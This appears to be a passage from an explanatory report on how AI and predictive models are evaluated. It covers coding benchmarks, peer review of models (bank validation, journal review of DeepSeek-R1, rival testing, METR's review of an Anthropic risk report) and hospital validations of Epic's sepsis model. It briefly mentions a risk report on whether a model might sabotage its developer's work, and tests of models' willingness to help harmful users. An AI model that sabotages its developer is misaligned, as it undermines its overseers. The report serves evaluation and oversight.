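The tests also accept work that a customer might reject. METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems, from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after allowing for how often they rejected human work. Their reasons ranged from poor style to the fix not correcting the fault. METR doesn't treat this as a limit on the models' ability, because the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would usually revise the work after comments. Newer models may also do better.

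METR found far fewer cases of tests rejecting good work than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and would have accepted a fix on only one. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and a test can be too strict even when the fix it rejects isn't good. With only 27 problems, the true share could also be as high as 18%.

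### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the change

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks from their own work, spending more than 40 hours on each. Programs check whether the code works, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A model also adapts the tests to the names in the submitted code, so that a correct fix doesn't fail only because of a name such as `get_annotation`. The maintainers check whether the grading is too lax by trying to pass with deliberately bad code, and whether it is too strict by writing an unusual but valid solution.

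The maintainers mark a requirement as a "blocker" if they would refuse a change that broke it. A submission that breaks any blocker scores zero, and other submissions get a weighted score for quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

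Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. An acceptable change can still lose points for quality, so the score is not the share of its changes that maintainers would accept. The share that clears every blocker must be at least 45.5%. Cognition has an interest in what counts as good AI programming, although its own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% on the old version to 23.9% on the new one.

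Maintainers' standards may also be stricter than a customer needs. In one task from the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For long warnings, it used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer had made consistent use of the function mandatory because a later change to the function could split the warnings in two. A company that will maintain the program for ten years should probably agree with the maintainer. Someone who needs to run a program only once has no reason to care, and the older kind of test may better reflect what that person needs.

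### Average quality and the worst errors

FrontierCode's blockers stop good style from making up for a serious fault. But the lowest possible score is zero, so a change that would delete a customer's database lowers a model's score no more than one that mishandles a warning. Any average score has some version of this problem, because it sets how many small successes make up for one disaster.

Disastrous errors can be very rare, as they are with licence-plate cameras. The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police wrongly stopped or arrested people after errors involving these cameras. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases, and human errors, such as an officer entering the wrong plate, caused the rest. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake.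 In one of these, in Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a Flock camera had misread the plate of a couple whose six-week-old baby was in the back seat. The institute thinks its count is too low, but Flock's cameras read more than 20 billion plates a month, so even thousands of such cases would not visibly change an accuracy figure.

An insurer can see the difference by estimating what errors cost. Suppose it is choosing between two assistants to answer 50,000 questions a year. A serious error, which convinces a family not to claim for a loss that its policy covers, does $20,000 of harm on average. Any other wrong answer costs $5 in a clerk's time.

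| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96% | 93% |
| Wrong answers a year | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Serious errors among them | 40 | 5 |
| Cost of serious errors | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of other errors | $9,800 | $17,475 |
| Total cost | $809,800 | $117,475 |

Assistant A has a better score than Assistant B but does about seven times as much harm. A random test of 1,000 questions would probably not reveal this, since there is a 45% chance that A would make no serious errors on it. If serious errors occur only on questions about whether a policy covers a loss, and the insurer gets 1,000 of those a year, then on a separate test of 500 such questions A would make about 20 serious errors and B two or three.

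## What peer review of a model involves

An insurer that buys an assistant can seldom see how the vendor chose its test cases, graded the answers or counted the failures. When the vendor adds that peers reviewed the model, the insurer is relying on someone else to have looked. "Peer review" can refer to four quite different practices:

| | Colleagues | Journal referees | A rival developer | Outside reviewer of a written case |
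|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Validation staff at US banks | DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | METR on Anthropic, 2026 |
| What they see | Design, data and test results, but less for a bought model | Manuscript, supplement and the authors' replies | The other company's released models | The written case and some unpublished evidence |
| Do they run tests? | Yes | Not usually | Yes, their own | Not for this review, though METR had tested the model separately |
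| Can they stop a release? | They can stop the bank using a model, if they have the authority | No, only the paper | No | No |
| What becomes public | Usually nothing | The paper, and often the referees' reports | Both companies' findings | The review, unless the developer vetoes it |

### Colleagues who did not build the model

The fullest account of how colleagues should review a model comes from banking. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, and it applied to US banks for fifteen years. Under this guidance, the people who validated a model generally had no part in building or using it and no stake in the verdict. The regulators suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work. They also suggested checking whether validators had any influence by looking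 for cases in which a bank had changed a model because of their findings. A customer can ask a vendor for similar cases. If the vendor's reviewers have approved every model they reviewed, the customer can't tell from that record whether the models were excellent or the reviewers were powerless.

The regulators wanted to keep a model's users out of validation, even though they know the work best, because users rarely challenge errors that benefit them. A lending department with a sales target won't complain about a model that approves too many loans, and an insurer's claims manager might be slow to question an assistant that talks policyholders out of claiming. Developers and users could still do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own.

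Before a bank used a model, validators examined its design and assumptions and checked that the data behind it were "reasonably representative of the bank's portfolio". They might also change the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs changed sharply. Once the model was in use, they compared its predictions with what happened and tracked how often staff overrode it, because frequent overrides suggest a fault. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until someone fixed them, and to reject the model if nobody could.

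The guidance also applied to models that banks bought. The bank is then the customer, and its validators can test the vendor's model on the bank's own loans. This is the only one of the four practices in which a model is tested directly on a customer's tasks, and it covers only one customer. A vendor's own staff can be just as rigorous, but they must rely on what the vendor knows about its customers' work.

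In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a shorter and looser text. The Federal Reserve still recommends effective challenge, but now says that the rigour of a review matters more than how the bank organises its risk management. The new text drops the recommendation that banks review every model at least once a year. It also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls. The 2011 text made an exception only where a lack of data or some other limitation made validation infeasible. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

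Since the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, bankers have to sort out many of their concerns about it themselves, as American Banker (2026) observed. In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence". The framework suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. But the framework sets no enforceable standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). If a bank says its staff validated a language model, a customer therefore has to ask what rules the bank set for itself.

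### Referees at a scientific journal

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through mathematics and programming problems step by step before it answers. Anyone could download it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, appeared in *Nature* that September. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through a journal's peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The referees could have delayed the paper but had no say over the model, which people had already downloaded 10.9 million times from one website alone by the time the paper appeared.

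In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. It also clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data it had used and the model's safety. In the supplement to the final paper, DeepSeek revealed that training had cost about $294,000, on top of some $6 million for the underlying model.

The referees' exchanges with DeepSeek also covered a suspicion, reported in the press, that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by AI. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that this was right. Tunstall was reassured less by DeepSeek's answers than by other laboratories' attempts to replicate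 the method, which suggested that it works well without such copying.

Authors don't have to accept all of a referee's views, either. The published paper still describes an "aha moment" in which the model rethinks a problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also refereed the paper, thinks people have described the model's outputs in overly human terms. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, he says that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, which lets others check and improve its methods. But he adds that a fixed set of problems can't show whether a model reasons or remembers answers from its training data. DeepSeek's supplement includes results on fresh problems, which partly address this concern.

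Journals can make their reviews more useful by publishing them. Nature (2025) has let authors publish the referees' reports and their own replies since 2020, and now publishes them automatically for accepted research papers submitted from 16 June 2025. Readers can then see what the referees questioned and how the authors responded, instead of knowing only that the paper passed review. Tunstall similarly argues that it is very hard to judge whether AI models pose risks unless developers share much of the process publicly.

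Guo and colleagues tested R1 on about 20 benchmarks, including competition mathematics, exam questions and public programming problems. The referees could judge whether the results supported claims about reasoning. The main problem for a customer such as an insurer is that nobody had claimed the benchmarks represented its work. The paper's list of limitations may be more useful to a buyer than its scores. R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators, and was relatively poor at producing output in a fixed structure. It also might mix languages when someone wrote to it in a language other than Chinese or English, which would matter to an insurer with many Spanish-speaking policyholders.

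The paper also rates the safety of R1 alone as moderate, comparable to an older OpenAI model, and the safety of R1 with DeepSeek's "risk control system" as superior. A company that downloads R1 and runs it without that system should rely on the moderate rating.

Some months later, the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* published a critical commentary on the paper. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a post by the commentary's author, explains the criticisms. The paper's main text describes the training data in one sentence. The 83-page supplement gives the number of mathematics problems and the amount of code DeepSeek used, but not exactly where the data came from or whether they were biased. The safety tests were thorough but static, while real attackers adapt. The post also criticizes the paper for not discussing who is responsible if the model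 produces harmful content.

The complaint about data is the most serious for anyone who wants to rely on the scores, because a reader who doesn't know what was in the training data can't rule out that it included the test questions. The complaint about responsibility is a fair comment on the industry, but a customer would have to settle responsibility in a contract, whatever the referees had asked for.

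### Testing by a rival

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market, so neither company could delay the other's release, and by August both had released newer models.

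In one of OpenAI's tests, the models had to answer factual questions from memory. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure, while o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes. An insurer would care about this difference, because an assistant that often declines sends work back to the staff, and one that guesses may mislead policyholders. But the test questions were deliberately hard, and an insurer's assistant can search the policies instead of relying on memory.

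Anthropic mostly looked for misbehaviour in invented situations. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or Anthropic's own models to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. Both companies had relaxed some of their safeguards for the exercise so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. This was sensible for studying the models, but it means the results don't describe the products customers were using.

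A rival developer has the skill and computing power to test a model thoroughly, and no desire to flatter it. It also brings tests that the other company is unlikely to have tuned its model to pass. But it may not know how to get the best results from an unfamiliar model, and it gains if the other company's product looks bad. When two developers test each other's models and publish at the same time, each is probably more restrained because the other is about to report on its models, though this could also make both too polite. A customer would learn more from an exchange between two vendors of insurance assistants, each with its own set of real claims questions.

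### An outside review of a developer's written case

A developer can also ask an outsider to examine its written argument that a model is acceptable. Anthropic did this with the part of its February 2026 *Risk Report* where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' work could greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI.

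Anthropic had few tests left that were hard enough to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. Eleven people chose the lowest option, "unlikely", and five chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

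METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this evidence. The lowest option covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at one in a thousand. Sixteen such answers can't show that a risk is very low. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards lower answers. METR's own trials with programmers had also led it to doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

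The follow-up caused two further problems. Anthropic spoke only to employees whose answers implied more risk, so changes of mind could move the result in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

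METR considered the small sample a minor problem and the coarse answer options a significant one. This seems right, because asking another hundred employees would only have produced more answers of "below 50%". A larger survey would still have been better, and it was feasible, since METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work for a separate project at about the same time.

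The argument also had two gaps that even a perfect survey would not have closed. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, but did not explicitly argue that models will automate AI research first. It also considered only full automation, though progress could still become dangerously fast if a model ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

For each main claim, METR separately graded the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the claim, so it could fault the reasoning and still agree with the conclusion. Its agreement rested largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had measured Opus 4.6's abilities itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only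 Anthropic's evidence. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so a reviewer at that point would have had a weaker basis for agreeing.

The review led to changes in the text but not in the survey. METR wrote an updated version assuming that Anthropic would correct the description of the survey, and advises readers to use the original.

The review's method would work just as well on a vendor's case for an insurance assistant, though the review itself does not address whether Opus 4.6 is good at any customer's job. The vendor's case could easily contain the same faults. Suppose a grader marks 960 of 1,000 answers correct and 40 wrong. The vendor rechecks only the 40, finds that ten were right, and reports a success rate of 97%. If it had also rechecked the 960 and found 20 of them wrong, the rate would have been 95%. A reviewer can find this fault without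 running the assistant, by asking which answers the vendor rechecked.

### What reviewers know and what they can see

A reviewer may understand models but not the customer's work. The 2011 banking guidance called for both technical expertise and familiarity with the line of business. METR thought AI research would probably give early warning of automation in other fields, but it did not look into this deeply because it lacked expertise in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. With the insurance assistant, a statistician would probably notice that an analyst had dropped 125 timeouts from the results, and an experienced claims handler would notice an answer that left out the deadline. A vendor that appoints only one of them will probably miss one of the problems.

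Competent reviewers still need access. METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it could only say that it had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Banks face a similar problem with models they buy, because the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. They can partly compensate by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. Reviewers checking whether an assistant can handle claims need the test questions, the graded answers and a chance to ask it their own questions, but they don't necessarily need to see how it works inside.

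Access is of little use to reviewers who don't have time to use it. Suppose a grader has wrongly accepted 30 of 1,000 answers. A reviewer who has one afternoon and rechecks 20 answers at random has a 54% chance of seeing none of the 30. If the reviewer has a week and rechecks 100, the chance falls to 4%. METR sent Anthropic its first list of disagreements 19 days after it received the unpublished evidence, and its final text after 52 days. A vendor that mentions a peer review should be able to say how long it lasted and how many answers the reviewers looked at.

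### Who can suppress a review

A reviewer's independence depends partly on whether the company can block or edit an unwelcome result. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. To its credit, Anthropic let an unfavourable review appear without removing anything. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, which makes a veto less dangerous because people would notice if the review never appeared. In future, METR wants companies to have only a right to redact. When it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report.

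Someone also has to decide whether to hold a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on that report. A developer that can choose when to invite reviewers could invite them only when its case is strong. Customers should therefore ask whether the current release was reviewed and how many of the vendor's other recent releases were.

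Even a fully independent reviewer may be unable to publish everything. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic document, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions unless the report says otherwise. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they know that someone outside the company has read it and how that person assessed it.

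The same arrangement would suit a vendor whose test set includes policyholders' medical letters, but it works only if the reviewer sees more than the public does. A document with no redactions can still leave out a great deal. Anthropic's argument about automated research relied substantially on unpublished tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

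### Whether review takes too long or exposes secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only two or three months apart in 2026, and a review as long as METR's before each release would have taken much of that time. Customers also lose out when a better model arrives late.

The insurer can estimate the harm from waiting for a review and from releasing without one. Suppose it handles 50,000 questions a year and gets 4% wrong, and a new version of the assistant should reduce this to 3%. During a seven-week review, the old version would give about 67 more wrong answers than the new one would have. If the new version is instead worse and gets 7% wrong, releasing it without a review and noticing after seven weeks would lead to about 200 extra wrong answers. The review is therefore worth the wait only if there is more than about a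 one in four chance that the new version is worse, even if reviewers were certain to detect the problem. If the insurer wouldn't notice the problem for a year, there would be 1,500 extra wrong answers, and a chance of about 4% would be enough to justify the review.

The case for review before release is therefore strongest where faults are slow to show up in use. Users of a coding tool will notice broken programs on the first day, but a family that wrongly believes its insurance policy doesn't cover a ruined kitchen may never discover the mistake.

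A vendor can also shorten the delay by having reviewers examine the test cases, grading rules and pass mark while engineers are still training the model, so that only the results are left to review at the end. The vendor could meanwhile release the new version for questions about office hours and keep the old one for questions about cover. Banks can do much the same under the 2026 guidance if they need a model urgently.

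These reviews give less support to the fear of exposing secrets. DeepSeek got through *Nature*'s review without publishing its training data, which is what its critic complained about. Anthropic showed METR unpublished evidence under a nondisclosure agreement and found nothing in the review that it needed to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to models that were already on sale.

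Customers' records are harder to share with a reviewer because they don't belong to the vendor. An insurer that lent its claims files for a test may have forbidden the vendor to show them to anyone else. The vendor could ask to let a reviewer read the files on the insurer's computers, or to share them with names and addresses removed. Removing details can make the files less useful, since a claims handler may need the address to tell whether a house stands on a flood plain. If the insurer refuses, the reviewer can still check the grading rules and the arithmetic, but has to take the vendor's word that the questions were real.

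## A hospital sepsis model tested by its vendor and by hospitals

Some customers can check a vendor's figures against their own records. A hospital that runs a warning model, for example, has the model's stored scores and knows which patients later became ill. Researchers at several US hospitals have used such records to test models from Epic Systems, which has about 41% of the US inpatient market for electronic health records.

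The best-studied of these models warns of sepsis. About one in three patients who die in hospital have the condition. Prompt treatment saves lives, but early signs are easy to miss. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model uses items in a patient's record, such as vital signs and medication, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic told customers that the model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was between 0.76 and 0.83.

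### The first model at Michigan

In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

The hospital raised an alert when a patient's score reached 6. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%) and missed 1,709. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

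Epic disputed the study, saying in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the researchers ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model and that their threshold was relatively low. According to Epic, that threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. But Epic itself suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds.

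The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers pointed out that this was only 7% of all sepsis cases, while Epic told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Both descriptions are fair. The hospital would have received about 38 alerts for each of those patients, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much earlier treatment helps.

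### Why Epic and Michigan got different figures

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that using these definitions trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although a warning would help most in the cases they miss.

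The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to those of two federal health agencies. The definition also accepted some diagnosis codes, but only if vital signs and test results supported them. Another hospital, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, reported an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model. That result supports Singh's view that Epic's figure was accurate under Epic's definition of sepsis.

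Timing had an even larger effect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They kept the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which scores counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
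| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An evaluator could honestly report that this model was very good, mediocre or no better than chance. The last row matters most to a doctor, because a warning adds little after the doctor has ordered treatment. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

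The fall probably happened partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the score can rise, and the model then appears to have predicted something the doctor already knew. Researchers call this label leakage. The model also has less information early in a stay, which probably explains some of the fall. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded scores after the first such order. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that both causes contributed.

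In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), the results from two Houston emergency departments also depend on timing. The first model raised an alert at some point in about 41% of the visits that involved sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%.

A third proposed cause is that Epic developed the model on data from three health care organisations. A later study of nine hospitals partly supports this. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Three organisations are unlikely to include every such mix of patients.

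### Accuracy figures that only customers can read

The Michigan researchers complained that the spread of such products had created "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that customers could see the full formula and read about the model's accuracy and training on a customer website. Both statements can be true. A hospital with a good data team could have discovered that Epic defined sepsis from billing records, and adjusted its expectations. But outside researchers couldn't compare the documents with published results, and a hospital that hadn't yet bought the system might not have known what to ask. Singh argued in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that the developer alone decides what goes into such a document.

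Access to Epic's documents had not improved much by the time hospitals tested the second model. One group of researchers got Epic's AUROC for the model, 0.83 to 0.86, from a video meeting with two Epic employees. Another group gives Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88. The difference is small, but someone without the documents can't find out what caused it.

### The second model in four health systems

Epic released the second version in 2022. The company replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees, trained them on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing records, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

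Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, including Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU). All four had tuned the model to their own patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

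| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 (approximate) | 190 | 150 | 85 | 55 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

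The results broadly support Epic's range. OHSU fell inside it, Michigan was just below it, and the other two did better than Epic had reported. The new model also outperformed the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites.

The second version also seems to depend less on what doctors have already noticed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

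Most alerts were still false at all four sites because, as with Roseville's cameras, few of the cases the tool checks are true ones. The alert thresholds also differed between sites, which is a less familiar problem. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Emory's staff would have received many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

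One weakness of the study could have made the model look better than it is. The hospitals were already acting on the new model's alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so some alerts could have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. This probably didn't happen often, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and all four sites had previously used alerts from the old model.

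### Patients the test left out

The last row of the table covers patients whom the model couldn't score reliably. In its own tests, Epic found that scores in the first hour varied too much if the patient had no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. It therefore advised discarding those scores. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available.

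The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the model works when it has enough data, but a hospital also wants to know what share of all its sepsis patients will get a warning. At Michigan, 70% of cases remained after the exclusion, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of the total. The same calculation gives between 48% and 54% at the other sites. If the model ranked the excluded cases no better than chance, including them would lower Michigan's AUROC from 0.82 to about 0.72.

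A warning might not have helped many of these patients. They were ill when they arrived or soon afterwards, and staff may already have suspected an infection, because the definition includes only patients for whom doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The size of the gap depends partly on how quickly the hospital takes blood and runs the test, since faster hospitals will have fewer patients without a usable score.

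Including patients who are easy to rank can raise an AUROC, just as excluding difficult ones can. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to staff. In about 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 over all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

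Ranking a patient with pneumonia above one with a sprained ankle raises a model's AUROC, although doctors don't need help telling the two apart. This may partly explain why Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs in the four-system study, since half of their visits lasted less than about five hours. Wong and colleagues suggest two other reasons: OHSU and Michigan treat more complicated patients, and more of their sepsis cases begin after admission, when sepsis is harder to predict.

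### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues mainly wanted to see how the definition of sepsis changes the results, so they applied three common definitions to the same scores. All three require signs of failing organs, but they differ in their other criteria and in when sepsis is considered to start. Epic trained the model on Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research. SEP-1 is used to judge the quality of care in US hospitals, and public health officials use the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

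| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The third row uses a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. No definition is best on every measure. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but because it counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, a smaller share of alerts are correct. A vendor could choose SEP-1 to advertise a higher AUROC or Sepsis-3 to advertise fewer false alarms, and either figure would be accurate.

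The hospital should choose the definition according to what it wants the tool to do. If it mainly wants to improve its official quality scores, it needs results for SEP-1. If it wants to treat patients sooner, it might have doctors review a sample of records and see which definition best matches their judgement. Doctors won't agree on every case, as the differences between the official definitions suggest.

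### One score for each stay or one for each hour

Evaluators who agree on the patients and the definition of sepsis can still count the model's scores differently. The model's second version scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week has hundreds of scores. Evaluators usually keep only the highest score from each stay, ignoring any after sepsis began.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the usual analysis with one closer to a nurse's experience. They used 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston that had not tuned the model to their own patients. For the usual analysis, they took each patient's highest score, but for patients who developed sepsis they counted only scores from the eight hours before it began. For the alternative, they took the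 patient's recent scores at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours.

The first method gave an AUROC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one. The second gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. When the researchers assumed that staff would mute a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. Muting is a common way to spare staff repeated alarms, but an early false alarm can then silence a later correct alert.

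The usual method favors the model partly because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The method also discards false alarms that came well before a patient developed sepsis.

Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop. With a four-hour limit, their AUROC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.86. They calculated the AUROC differently, and their hospitals had tuned the model, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. Even so, staff at their four sites would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

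The right method depends on how the hospital will use the scores. If each alert interrupts a nurse, results for individual alerts are more informative. If the hospital uses the model to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, one score per patient is adequate. Under that use, staff at the four sites would have had to follow only four to eight alerts for each case.

### Epic's other tools

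The sepsis model became well known because its first version did badly, so it may not be typical of Epic's products. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found 22 independent studies of Epic's predictive tools and combined the results for each one:

| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Studies |
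|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
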